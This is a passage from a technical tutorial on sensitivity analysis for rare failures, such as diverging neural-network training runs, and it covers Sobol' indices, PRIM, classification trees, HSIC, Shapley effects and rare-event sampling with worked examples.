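In the example, $P(\text{fail} \mid \eta)$ has a variance of 0.079. Dividing this by the variance of the failure indicator, 0.405 × 0.595 = 0.241, gives a first-order index of 0.33 for $\eta$. The curvature also has a first-order index of 0.33, and the interaction between the two accounts for the remaining 0.34, so each total index is 0.67.

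By Bayes' rule, $P(\text{fail} \mid x) = p\,r(x)$, where $r(x)$ is the density ratio $f(x \mid \text{fail})/f(x)$. Since $p$ is a constant, the variance of $P(\text{fail} \mid X_i)$ is $p^2$ times the variance of $r$. The average of $r$ over the whole sample is 1, so its variance is

$$\int \left(r(x)-1\right)^2 f(x)\,dx = \int \frac{\left(f(x \mid \text{fail}) - f(x)\right)^2}{f(x)}\,dx.$$

Statisticians call this integral the chi-square divergence, $\chi^2_i$, between the input's distribution among the failures and its original distribution. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Substituting it gives an exact result:

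$$S_i = \frac{p^2\,\chi^2_i}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\chi^2_i.$$

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula with $\chi^2_i$ written as the variance of the density ratio, and so do Derennes and colleagues. For the learning rate in the example, $\chi^2$ is 0.482 and $p/(1-p)$ is 0.680, so their product is again 0.33. In the spreadsheet, if the analyst records only whether the learning rate was above 0.003, $\chi^2$ is 4.61 and $p/(1-p)$ is 0.136, so this yes-or-no input has an index of 0.63.

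Sobol' indices of the label and the Smirnov statistic $D$ are therefore two ways of measuring the distance between the same distributions. $D$ takes the largest gap between cumulative curves, while the chi-square divergence adds up squared gaps between densities. The Sobol' index has an advantage when failures lie at both ends of a range. An input that decides every outcome has a first-order index of 1 wherever its dangerous values are, whereas $D$ fell to 0.5 when they were split between the two ends. (Kernel and Shapley measures, which come up later, build on the same comparison.)

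The score of 0.0014 comes from analyzing the final loss, which is the wrong output for a question about divergence. The same variance decomposition gives sensible answers when the output is whether the run diverged.

When failures are rare, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is tiny, so an input's first-order index can be small even if its failing and original distributions differ greatly. Derennes and colleagues studied a mass on two springs, struck by a force pulse, that fails about 9 times in 100,000. The failing and original distributions of the force's size hardly overlapped, with a distance of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its first-order index was only about 0.01, and the other five inputs scored even lower. Derennes and colleagues correctly concluded that no input could cause a failure alone, but anyone who read 0.01 as "unimportant" would have dismissed the input whose distribution changed most.

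### When the variance is worth explaining

Turning an output into a label loses information. In the spreadsheet, a run that finishes at 2.8 and one that finishes at 3.3 both count as passes, but a team deciding how much training data to buy cares about the difference. In this case the output varies smoothly, no handful of runs dominates it, and a change anywhere in its range matters about equally, so the variance is a fair summary of what the team wants to control. Sobol' indices then extract more information from each run than any pass/fail method can. Scholbeck and colleagues mention a 2014 study by Hutter and others that decomposed the performance of trained models over their hyperparameters in this way.

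Variance-based indices can mislead even when the function is smooth. Spagnol and colleagues also examine the polynomial $(X_1-1)^2 + 2(2X_2^2-X_1)^2$, with both inputs between −10 and 10. The first-order index is close to 1 for $X_2$ and practically 0 for $X_1$, so an analyst might fix $X_1$ at its mean of 0. But the function reaches its minimum only at $X_1=1$, so an analyst who fixes $X_1$ at 0 cannot find it. Most of the variance comes from very high function values, which are irrelevant to someone looking for the lowest.

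### Small first-order indices, large totals

*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko et al., 2018) applied Sobol' indices to the pass/fail label in two test problems. In the first, a run fails when the weighted sum $X_1 - 6X_2 + 4X_3$ of normally distributed inputs exceeds 16. The total indices for these inputs were 0.20, 0.94 and 0.73, in line with the sizes of their weights, and a fourth input with no effect on failure had a total index of 0.

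The second problem uses the Ishigami function, a standard test case with strong interactions. A run fails when

$$\sin X_1 + 7\sin^2 X_2 + 0.1\,X_3^4\sin X_1 + 7 < 0,$$

with each input uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Out of 100,000 runs, 614 failed.

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Chi-square divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.023 | 0.82 | 3.8 |
| $X_2$ | 0.010 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
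| $X_3$ | 0.067 | 0.93 | 10.8 |

The indices come from Lemaître and colleagues, and the last column is the first-order index divided by $p/(1-p) = 0.0062$. They judged that Sobol' indices failed to discriminate between the inputs here. The first-order indices suggest that no input matters by itself, while the total indices suggest that all three matter a great deal in combination.

The sum can be negative only if $\sin X_1$ is below about −0.65, so every failure has a value of $X_1$ between −2.43 and −0.71. $D$ for $X_1$ is therefore at least 0.61, and a plot of its two cumulative curves would show the range where failures occur. Although $X_1$ has a first-order index of 0.023, keeping it positive would prevent every failure.

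Lemaître and colleagues proposed a measure that recovers some of this. They reweighted the same 100,000 runs as if one input had a different mean or variance, and recalculated the failure probability. Raising the mean of $X_1$ or reducing the variance of $X_3$ cut the probability sharply, while moving the mean of $X_2$ or $X_3$ in either direction tended to raise it. But changing one input at a time still does not reveal the shape of the failure region, which consists of six separate pockets where $X_1$ is negative, $X_2$ is near $-\pi$, 0 or $\pi$, and $X_3$ is near $-\pi$ or $\pi$. The high total indices indicate that such combinations exist, but not where they are.

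## How are failures found that depend on combinations of inputs?

Comparing failing and healthy runs one input at a time can miss a cause completely. Suppose a team can choose between two tokenisers, the programs that split text into the pieces a language model reads. The team sets this choice separately in the data pipeline and in the model, and training fails whenever the two settings differ. If the team picks both settings at random, half the failing runs use the first tokeniser in the pipeline, and so do half the healthy runs. The same is true of the model's setting. Neither setting alone distinguishes failing runs from healthy ones, even though the two together determine whether a run fails.

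In a numerical example from Ratto and colleagues, two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, follow the same normal distribution centred on 0, and a run fails if $X_1X_2 > 0$, meaning that the inputs have the same sign. Whatever value $X_1$ takes, $X_2$ has the same sign half the time. The failure probability is 1/2 at every value of either input, so the two cumulative curves coincide and $D$ is 0 for both. In their sample, the scores were 0.049 and 0.036 because of sampling noise. The total Sobol' index does detect the effect. It is 1 for each input when applied to the pass/fail label, as Roux, Loisel and Buis (2022) do in *Inverting Regional Sensitivity Analysis to reveal sensitive model behaviors*.

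So a large $D$ shows that an input matters, but an input with a small $D$ may matter too. Osidele and Beck (2003), in *An Inverse Approach to the Analysis of Uncertainty*, explain that inputs which enter a model as a product or a quotient can compensate for one another, which brings each input's curves closer together. A score of exactly 0 requires a special symmetry. When Ratto and colleagues moved the threshold to $X_1X_2 > 1$, both scores rose to about 0.17, because extreme values of either input now made failure more likely. Partial masking is more common, and they advise checking low-scoring inputs with another method before dismissing them.

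### Where correlation stops helping

The next check is the correlation between pairs of inputs within the failing group. This works for the product, where the failing runs had a correlation of 0.59 and fill two opposite quadrants when plotted.

Checking correlations between pairs of inputs can miss a failure that depends on three. If a run fails when $X_1X_2X_3 > 0$, knowing the signs of any two inputs still leaves the chance of failure at 1/2. Every $D$ is 0, and so is the correlation between every pair. Only a method that considers all three inputs at once can find the rule. Plotting every combination is not very practical either, since the 19 parameters of the Peel Inlet model make 171 pairs and 969 triples.

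Even for a pair of inputs, the size of the correlation depends on the distributions the analyst samples from. Ratto and colleagues modelled an infection in a village of 1,000 people. The infection dies out if 1,000 times the product of an infection coefficient and a contact coefficient is less than the sum of the recovery and death rates. They kept this condition fixed and tried three distributions for the contact coefficient, each more concentrated near 0 than the last. Among the runs in which the infection died out, the correlations between the two coefficients were −0.74, −0.38 and −0.17, respectively.

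### Splitting the space into dense and sparse parts

Spear, Grieb and Shang (1994), in *Parameter uncertainty and interaction in complex environmental models*, extended regional sensitivity analysis to describe regions defined by several inputs together. They were studying a model of toxic chemicals seeping from hazardous waste sites into groundwater. Their method, tree-structured density estimation, uses only the runs in the group of interest, here the failing ones, to search for the parts of the input space where those runs are concentrated.

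Osidele and Beck set out the steps. Say that part $j$ of the space takes up a share $S_j$ of the total volume and contains $m_j$ of the $m$ failing runs. Its relative density is

$$f_j = \frac{m_j/m}{S_j},$$

which is 1 if the part has as many failures as its size would predict. The method scores a division of the space by

$$L = -\sum_j f_j^2\,S_j,$$

where lower is better. The undivided space scores −1. The algorithm cuts each input's range into equal bins, tries a split at every bin edge of every input, and keeps the split that lowers $L$ the most. It then treats each of the two new parts in the same way, and stops when the best available split barely improves the score or when a part contains too few runs.

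In the gradient-descent example, where a run diverges if $\eta\lambda > 2$, the best first split is at a learning rate of about 0.033, though a split on $\lambda$ at about 33 is equally good. The part below the learning-rate split holds 51% of the volume but only 20% of the failures, and $L$ falls from −1 to −1.37. Later splits on $\lambda$ narrow the dense part down to the corner where both inputs are large. The splits form a tree, and the path from its root to each dense part lists limits on inputs that act together. Osidele and Beck also treat inputs higher in the tree as more critical.

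The method needs many failures. Spear and colleagues found that in models with more than 20 parameters, barely 5% of runs landed in the group of interest. Ratto and colleagues judged that such techniques "can be revealing when they work" but may lack the statistical power to tell real clusters from chance ones. Halving the 60 diverged runs in the team's spreadsheet three times would leave seven or eight in each part.

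### Classification trees

A classification tree uses the non-failing runs as well. The standard algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees), which Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017) describe in *Nonparametric Subgroup Identification by PRIM and CART*. At each step it tries every split of every input and keeps the one that leaves the two parts least mixed. For a pass/fail label, it measures mixing by the Gini index, $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of a part's runs that fail. The index is 0 if all the runs in a part have the same outcome and 0.5 if half of them fail.

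When the sample covers the space evenly, this criterion gives the same splits as the density method, so the tree's first split in the example is also at a learning rate of 0.033. Below that rate, 16% of runs diverge, compared with 65% above it. The best split of the runs above 0.033 is at a curvature of about 14. The two splits together define a region of high learning rate and high curvature that contains 70% of all failures, and 93% of the runs in it diverge.

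The product example is hard for a tree because any split of $X_1$ or $X_2$ leaves a failure rate of 50% on both sides, so the first split has no gain. If the algorithm stops when the gain is small, it stops immediately and returns a tree with no splits. If it continues, chance imbalances in the sample determine the first split, and the next split separates the outcomes well only if the first happens to fall near 0. An analyst who suspects this kind of interaction should let the tree grow deep and prune it afterwards.

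### Peeling a box

Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher introduced the patient rule induction method, or PRIM, in 1999. It searches for one box with a high failure rate instead of dividing up the whole input space. A box is a set of limits on the inputs, such as a learning rate above 0.01 and a warm-up shorter than 500 steps. For a categorical input such as the optimiser, the box lists the allowed categories.

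Ott and Hapfelmeier go through the algorithm:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. For each numerical input, consider removing the slice with the lowest values or the slice with the highest values. Each slice holds a small fraction of the runs in the box, usually 5% to 10%.
3. Remove the slice whose loss leaves the highest failure rate in the box.
4. Repeat until the box holds fewer runs than a chosen minimum.
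5. Try adding thin slices back at the edges, and keep them for as long as the failure rate does not fall. This step, called pasting, corrects earlier cuts that later ones made unnecessary.

The "patience" in the name refers to the thin slices. A tree that halves its data at every split has about 16 of 500 runs left in each part after five splits. Peeling off 5% of the remaining runs at a time takes about 45 steps to reach 50 runs, so one poor cut has little effect. To find a second failure region, the analyst removes the runs in the first box and starts again.

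PRIM also handles the product example more easily than a tree with an early stopping rule. Its first few slices are arbitrary, but if they remove more negative than positive values of $X_1$, then removing negative values of $X_2$ raises the failure rate. The box shrinks into one quadrant, and a second search finds the other. This is not guaranteed in general. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, point out that PRIM is a hill-climbing search, which always takes the best next step and can get stuck at a local optimum. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) cites earlier work showing that PRIM can fail in high-dimensional spaces with two or more separate peaks.

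### Scenario discovery, coverage and density

Much of PRIM's use in factor mapping comes from policy analysis. In the 2000s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began simulating a policy under thousands of possible futures and searching for the conditions under which it failed, a method they called scenario discovery. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes its purpose as finding futures that may lead to unacceptable outcomes, so that decision makers can hedge against them. Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the approach in a 2010 paper, *Thinking inside the box*.

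They judge a box by three criteria. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and density is the share of runs inside it that fail:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failing runs in the box}}{\text{all failing runs}}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failing runs in the box}}{\text{all runs in the box}}.$$

Coverage and density are what machine learning calls recall and precision, as the lecture *Scenario discovery* (2025) points out. In the spreadsheet, the rule "learning rate above 0.003" has a coverage of 92% and a density of 73%. The third criterion is interpretability, usually measured by the number of boxes and the number of inputs with limits. Enlarging a box tends to raise coverage and lower density. PRIM records every box it produces as it shrinks the original one, so the analyst can see the whole trade-off and choose a box.

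The gradient-descent example shows how well boxes can approximate a triangular failure region. Let $u = \log_{10}\eta + 3$ and $v = \log_{10}\lambda$, so that both range from 0 to 3. A run diverges when $u + v > 3.301$.

| Rule that predicts divergence | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| $u > 1.65$ ($\eta$ above 0.045, any curvature) | 75% | 67% |
| $u$ and $v$ both above 1.0 ($\eta$ above 0.01, $\lambda$ above 10) | 87% | 79% |
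| $\eta$ above 0.033 and $\lambda$ above 14 (the tree's two splits) | 70% | 93% |
| $u$ and $v$ both above 1.65 ($\eta$ above 0.045, $\lambda$ above 45) | 50% | 100% |
| Nine boxes arranged as a staircase | 90% | 100% |
| $u + v > 3.301$ | 100% | 100% |

With unlimited data, PRIM would raise the two lower limits in turn, passing close to the box at 1.0 and reaching a density of 100% at about 1.65. No single box without healthy runs can cover more of the failures, because a rectangle inside a right-angled triangle fills at most half of it. With $k$ boxes the best possible coverage is $k/(k+1)$, so 90% coverage requires nine boxes.

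A rule on the sum $u+v$ needs one limit and classifies every run correctly. An analyst can get the same benefit by adding a column that combines inputs, here the product $\eta\lambda$. Taking logarithms of the inputs one by one does not help PRIM or a tree, because both use only the order of the values and so put the same runs in the same boxes whether the column contains $\eta$ or $\log_{10}\eta$.

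The theory of gradient descent suggests that product. Without a theory, the analyst can look for a sloping edge in the plots of input pairs, or add a few plausible combinations, such as the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and check whether one limit on a combination can replace separate limits on two inputs. A short list of combinations is better, because each extra column gives the algorithm another chance to fit noise.

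### Slanted and curved boundaries

Logistic regression finds a weighted sum of the inputs by itself. It models the failure probability $P$ as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k,$$

and the boundary where $P = 1/2$ is a straight line, or a flat surface with more inputs. The course notes CEVE 421/521's *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery* list its familiar coefficients and its probabilities as strengths and the straight boundary as its weakness.

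The accuracy of the fitted line depends heavily on the units of the inputs. With $u$ and $v$ as inputs, the line can match the true boundary exactly. With $\eta$ and $\lambda$ themselves, the boundary is a hyperbola, and even the best straight line misclassifies about one run in six. In the product example, a logistic regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ gives both a coefficient of about 0, so it misses their combined effect, as $D$ does. The regression can detect this effect if the analyst thinks to add the column $X_1X_2$.

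Analysts can also rotate the axes before using PRIM. Among the diverged runs in the gradient-descent example, $u$ and $v$ have a correlation of −0.5, so principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and least, gives $u-v$ and $u+v$. A single limit on $u+v$ then describes the failure region exactly. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, caution that the same rotation must be used for the entire space, that rotated inputs are harder to interpret, and that the technique works poorly with categorical inputs.

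For a curved boundary, the analyst can fit a surrogate model, or metamodel, which is a fast approximation to the slow function, trained on the runs already done. The surrogate may predict the label or a continuous quantity to which the analyst applies the failure threshold. It takes a fraction of a second to evaluate, so a team could test a million settings on it and plot where the predicted failures lie. Ratto and colleagues consider this more powerful than filtering alone. They were sceptical of Gaussian emulators, a popular type that interpolates between runs, and thought these work in practice only if a few inputs have clear effects and interactions are mild, because the number of quantities to estimate grows with the number of inputs.

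A random forest, which averages many randomised trees, is another possible surrogate. Pappenberger, Iorgulescu and Beven (2006) use forests for regional sensitivity analysis in *Sensitivity analysis based on regional splits and regression trees (SARS-RT)*. One of their measures is how much the prediction error rises when an input's values are shuffled among the runs. If a forest has learned the product rule, shuffling $X_1$ makes half its predictions wrong, so $X_1$ gets a high score even though its $D$ is 0. They also shuffle groups of inputs, which tests combinations directly.

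Any surrogate may predict the boundary wrongly where it had few runs to learn from. Training a few new networks on either side of the predicted boundary can test it. A smooth surrogate also cannot follow a very irregular boundary.

### Checking a box on new runs

An algorithm that tries many slices will find some that look good by chance. Suppose the team had recorded ten inputs that have no effect on failure. With 60 failures in the 500 runs, a slice of 25 runs would contain three on average. But PRIM can choose among 20 slices, and there is a better than even chance that at least one contains no failures. PRIM removes that slice, which raises the failure rate in the remaining box, and repeats the search dozens of times. The final box may have a convincingly high failure rate even though none of the inputs affects failure.

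The same concern applies to real analyses. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software, reruns PRIM on Bryant and Lempert's data, which has 882 simulations, 89 of them cases of interest. The first box limits six inputs and contains 45 simulations, all cases of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. Because only 10% of all the simulations are of interest, a pure box of 45 is very unlikely to be an accident. But with so few points, some of the six limits could be artefacts of the sample. The density is also probably too optimistic, because it comes from the same simulations that PRIM used to draw the box.

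The remedy is to find the box using some of the runs and compute its coverage and density on the rest. If failures are scarce, the held-out estimate is rough. A team that sets aside 20 of its 60 failures and finds 14 of them in the box has an estimated coverage of 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Cross-validation uses the data more fully by rotating which runs are held out, and *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods* (Dazard, Choe and colleagues, 2015) adapts it to box peeling. If the spreadsheet has several seeds for each setting, all the seeds of a setting should be held out together or not at all. Otherwise, the held-out runs will be near copies of runs used to find the box.

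Combining many boxes also reduces overfitting. Kwakkel and Cunningham ran PRIM repeatedly on randomly chosen inputs and pooled the results, much as a random forest pools trees. In three published cases, the pooled results were more robust to new data than those of ordinary PRIM. The drawback is that the method no longer produces a single box.

### A readable rule or an accurate one

Ott and Hapfelmeier compared PRIM with CART on simulated data with six inputs, only two of which defined the subgroups. PRIM did better with few observations, a weak signal or two subgroups, and CART did better in simpler settings. However, one of the two versions of PRIM they tested was given the true size of the subgroup, which an analyst wouldn't know in practice.

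Ter Horst and colleagues tested the algorithms on shapes that boxes fit badly, using 10,000 points and a blurred boundary. On a rectangle turned by 45 degrees, PRIM's single box had 79% coverage and 80% density, and CART's three boxes had 70% and 86%. A tree that can make slanted splits, which ought to suit this shape, reached 80% coverage and 84% density, but it used two regions and its rules did not recover the four simple lines around the rectangle. On a barbell shape, this tree had 88% coverage and 79% density using four inequalities that each mixed both inputs, while PRIM had 68% coverage and 93% density with two plain boxes.

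They concluded that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice. That seems fair for these tests, but the result is weak evidence about slanted rules in general, because the slanted tree considered only a few directions at each split and chose each split without accounting for later ones. A slanted rule is both exact and short in the gradient-descent example.

How much accuracy to give up for a simple rule depends on who will use it. Lempert gives one scenario with two driving forces as an example of a result people can understand, but Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, found in two behavioural experiments that users preferred greater accuracy. A script that screens training configurations before launch can use a surrogate with hundreds of terms, since nobody has to remember it. An engineer choosing settings by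 hand is better off with a rule like "keep the learning rate below 0.01 unless the curvature is under 10", even though 13% of the failures in the example fall outside its box.

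## How can rare failures be analysed with few training runs?

A team that has enough compute for 200 training runs may see only 10 of them fail. The precision of a failure map then depends mostly on those 10, because extra healthy runs improve it very little once there are already many.

### How many failures a comparison needs

Chance alone gives a useless input a $D$ above 0, so the analyst needs a cut-off that such an input would exceed only 5% of the time. With $n_1$ failing and $n_2$ non-failing runs, the standard large-sample formula is

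$$D_{5\%} \approx 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1\,n_2}}.$$

| Runs | Failures | Cut-off, one input tested | Cut-off, ten inputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 60 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With 10 failures, an input needs a very strong effect to pass the test. Suppose no runs fail when an input is in the lowest third of its range, and failure is equally likely everywhere above that. If 5% of all runs fail, the input's true $D$ is about 0.35, and a test with 10 failures in 200 runs would miss the effect more often than not.

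The last column corrects for testing many inputs. If an analyst tests ten inputs that have no effect at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the test by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which for ten inputs raises the 1.36 in the formula to 1.73. With 20 inputs and 10 failures in 200 runs, which is about what Spear and colleagues described for large models, the corrected cut-off is 0.59. The learning rate's true score in the gradient-descent example is lower than this, at 0.51.

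A permutation test avoids the large-sample formula, which is only rough with 10 failures. The analyst shuffles the pass/fail labels among the runs a few thousand times, records the largest $D$ over all the inputs each time, and uses the value that 5% of the shuffles exceed as the threshold for $D$. This threshold also corrects for testing several inputs, and it is less strict than Bonferroni when some of the inputs are correlated.

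Loosening the definition of failure gives more failures to analyse without more training runs. For example, the team could count every run with a large loss spike, including those that recovered. The results would then apply to spikes, which may have different causes from divergence.

### Whether a run fails, and how badly

Raguet and Marrel distinguish target sensitivity analysis, which examines what determines whether a run fails, from conditional sensitivity analysis, which examines what makes the failing runs differ from one another. Suppose a team fine-tunes 200 models and 10 of them fail, meaning that more than 5% of their answers are harmful. The team could use a target analysis to find which settings push a model past 5%, which might include the share of harmful examples in the training data. It could use a conditional analysis to find why one failing model gives harmful answers 6%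 of the time and another 60%, which might depend on how long the fine-tuning lasted. A team that wants to avoid failures needs the target analysis. This also needs fewer training runs, because it compares the failing models with all the others, while a conditional analysis uses only the 10 failing models.

A target measure, like $D$, ranks the inputs but does not show at which values they become dangerous, so the analyst still needs the cumulative curves or a box.

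### A kernel measure for small and mixed samples

Raguet and Marrel recommend measures of statistical dependence for this task, including the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC uses a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that scores how similar two values are. Numerical inputs usually get a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. For a categorical input such as the optimiser, $k$ is 1 if the two values match and 0 if they don't.

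Let $X$ and $X'$ be an input's values in two random failing runs, and $Z$ and $Z'$ its values in two random runs from the whole sample. The squared kernel distance between the two distributions is

$$\gamma^2 = E[k(X,X')] + E[k(Z,Z')] - 2E[k(X,Z)].$$

It is 0 if failing runs resemble the whole sample as much as they resemble each other. With a Gaussian kernel, Spagnol and colleagues note, that happens only if the distributions are identical. For a pass/fail label, *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning* (2022), which applies the measure to neural network settings, gives

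$$\mathrm{HSIC} = p^2\,\gamma^2.$$

(Using the matching kernel for the label as well doubles the result, which does not affect the ranking.)

If a team used three optimisers equally often and the failing runs split 70%, 20% and 10% among them, the matching kernel gives $\gamma^2 = 0.21$. This is the sum of the squared differences between each optimiser's share of the failing runs and its share of all runs, so the order in which the optimisers are listed doesn't matter. HSIC is 0.0030 at the spreadsheet's failure rate of 12%, but would be 0.00002 at a failure rate of 1% with the same split, so raw values are comparable only between inputs in the same study. Analysts often divide HSIC by a normalising constant, but for a pass/fail label the result still contains the factor $p/(1-p)$, which also shrinks the label's first-order Sobol' indices when failures are rare.

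HSIC needs no special sample and works for groups of inputs. In the tokeniser example, where training fails if two settings differ, $\gamma^2$ is 0 for each setting alone but 0.25 for the pair. HSIC can therefore miss an interaction, as $D$ does, unless the analyst tests the right group of inputs. Its estimates are also less reliable for large groups.

The evidence that it ranks inputs better is mixed. Raguet and Marrel tried it on the Ishigami function with 1,000 runs, using the continuous output. It detected $X_3$, which has a first-order Sobol' index of 0 but acts through an interaction. Yet it made $X_2$, which accounts for 29% of the variance, appear to have no influence. On a simpler function of four inputs, its estimates varied less from sample to sample than those of the first-order Sobol' indices, but they didn't rank the inputs correctly any more often.

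### Letting near-failures count

Ten failures in 200 runs leave the analyst with 190 zeros, and a model that gave harmful answers 4.9% of the time gets the same zero as one that gave none. Raguet and Marrel suggest replacing the label with a weight that fades with distance from the critical region:

$$w(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(y)}{s}\right),$$

where $d(y)$ is how far the output $y$ lies outside the region and $s$ sets how quickly the weight fades. A failing run has a weight of 1. The analyst then computes HSIC, or a Sobol' index, for the weight instead of the label.

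Jaber, Chabridon and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators*, used this on 1,000 simulations of iron oxide building up in a nuclear plant over 50 years. They varied seven inputs and defined the critical region as more than 70% clogging. Early in the simulated period, no run was near 70%, so the target scores were negligible. The conditional scores were not negligible, but they had no useful meaning. As runs approached the threshold, the influential inputs began to stand out before the permutation test found them significant. Deposit porosity eventually ranked first, although particle diameter had mattered more for clogging in general during most of the period.

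They set $s$ to one fifth of the output's standard deviation, following earlier work, and conceded that the value "may seem arbitrary". The choice can matter a lot. Suppose the harmful-answer rates of the fine-tuned models have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so that $s$ is 0.4 points. A model at 4% is 1 point short of failing and gets a weight of 0.08. Doubling $s$ raises its weight to 0.29. With dozens of models near 4%, these near-failures could outweigh the 10 real failures. An analyst should at least try several values of $s$ and check that the ranking stays the same.

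The method also assumes that runs with outputs close to the region have similar causes to the failures. Final loss is a poor choice of output when training has a sharp threshold. In the gradient-descent example, a run with $\eta\lambda = 1.9$ is only 5% below the limit, but its loss shrinks by a factor of more than a billion over 100 steps, so it looks like one of the safest runs in the sample. The size of the factor that multiplies the weight at each step is a far better measure of how close the run came to diverging, because it is 0.9 for this run and reaches 1 at the limit.

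### Inputs that vary together

The inputs in old training logs are seldom independent. Engineers often raise the learning rate when they raise the batch size, for example, and Sobol' indices don't divide the variance cleanly among correlated inputs. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For a group of inputs $A$, let $v(A)$ be the share of the label's variance that the group jointly explains, which for a single input is its first-order Sobol' index. The analyst adds the inputs one at a time, credits each with the increase in $v$, and averages its credits over every possible order. These averages, called target Shapley effects, are never negative and add up to 1 if the inputs fully determine the label.

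In the gradient-descent example, $v$ is 0.33 for the learning rate or the curvature alone and 1 for the two together. Whichever is added first gets 0.33 and the other gets 0.67, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley effect of 0.5. The unused input $z$ gets 0. The two tokeniser settings also get 0.5 each, although neither explains anything alone. Shapley effects therefore include interactions that single-input measures miss, but they do not show how much of an input's effect comes from interaction.

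An input that has no effect on failure can still get credit for it if it is correlated with an input that does. Il Idrissi and colleagues tested a model that fails when $X_1 + 6X_2 + 4X_3$ exceeds 16, and added a fourth input that was correlated with $X_2$ but absent from the formula. The fourth input's share of the credit grew as the correlation approached 1 or −1. Similarly, if a team had always raised weight decay (a setting that pulls the weights towards 0) in step with the learning rate, both would get equal credit for divergence, and no calculation on those logs could separate their effects. The team could separate them by varying the two settings independently in new runs, which would often be a better use of effort than a more elaborate index.

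Calculating the effects directly takes over a million runs for six inputs, with 100 outer samples and three inner ones. Il Idrissi and colleagues also give a version that uses existing runs, treating those with similar settings as repeats of the same setting. They applied it to a model of a river flooding over a dyke, using 200,000 simulations, of which about 0.45% ended in a flood. It attributed 24% of the total effect to the flow rate, 23% to the friction of the riverbed, 17% to the downstream water level, and about 12% to each of the three remaining inputs.

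They attribute the 12% shares to interactions, but interactions are unlikely to explain the share for the length of the river stretch, which varied only between 4,990 and 5,010 metres. According to the model's formula, that whole range changes the water's depth by about 0.1%. The length was correlated only with the river's width, which hardly varied either. Bias is a more likely cause, because floods were so rare that the most similar runs were often not similar enough. Repeating the analysis 300 times gave a spread of only about one percentage point, but this would not reveal a bias that affects every repeat.

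Monteiro and colleagues have since developed an estimator that handles more than ten correlated inputs and needs only failing runs. But it has to estimate the density of those runs in a space with many dimensions, and ten failures are far too few for that.

### Sampling where failures are more common

Monteiro and colleagues give a rule of thumb for plain random sampling: estimating a failure probability of about $10^{-r}$ to within 10% takes about $10^{r+2}$ runs. For a failure probability of 1%, that means about 10,000 runs, of which about 100 fail. Engineers who study rare structural failures have several ways to collect failures with fewer runs.

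Importance sampling draws more runs from the settings that seem likely to fail, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. If the original density of settings is $f(x)$ and the analyst samples from $q(x)$, each run gets the weight $f(x)/q(x)$. In the spreadsheet, 15% of the runs had a learning rate above 0.003, and 73% of those diverged, compared with about 1% of the rest. Another 200 runs drawn the same way would give about 24 failures. If the team instead draws half of the 200 from above 0.003, it can expect about 74. Runs above 0.003 then get a weight of 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 and the others 0.85/0.5 = 1.7, which brings the estimated failure rate back to 12%.

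Settings that seem safe still need enough runs. If the team drew 198 of the 200 runs from above 0.003, the other two would each have a weight of 85, and a single failure between them would add 42 percentage points to the estimate. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio, 2022) shows that the weighted runs can also be used to estimate the target Shapley effects without further training runs, and more accurately than plain sampling when failures are rare, provided the original sampling was efficient. *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* (2022) does the same for HSIC.

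Subset simulation, which Raguet and Marrel trace to Au and Beck (2001), needs no prior guess about where the failures are. It reaches a rare failure through a series of easier thresholds. To find failures with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Train 200 networks at random settings and keep the 20 that came closest to failing. Their worst score sets the first threshold, which about 10% of settings pass.
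2. Start a chain from each of the 20. At each step, change the settings slightly and train again, moving to the new settings only if the result still passes the threshold. Nine steps per chain take 180 runs.
3. Take the 20 closest to failure from this new group of 200, which sets a threshold that about 1% of all settings pass, and repeat step 2.
4. The worst 20 of the last group are at about the 1-in-1,000 level.

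This takes 560 runs and yields about 20 failures, while 560 random runs would probably yield one or none. But the 20 failures provide less information than 20 independent ones, because runs in the same chain have similar settings. The method also requires a score that rises steadily as runs approach failure, and it can miss a failure region that has no near-failures around it. Time may be the bigger obstacle in training, because each step of a chain can start only after the previous one finishes. The procedure therefore takes 19 rounds of training, however many processors the team has.

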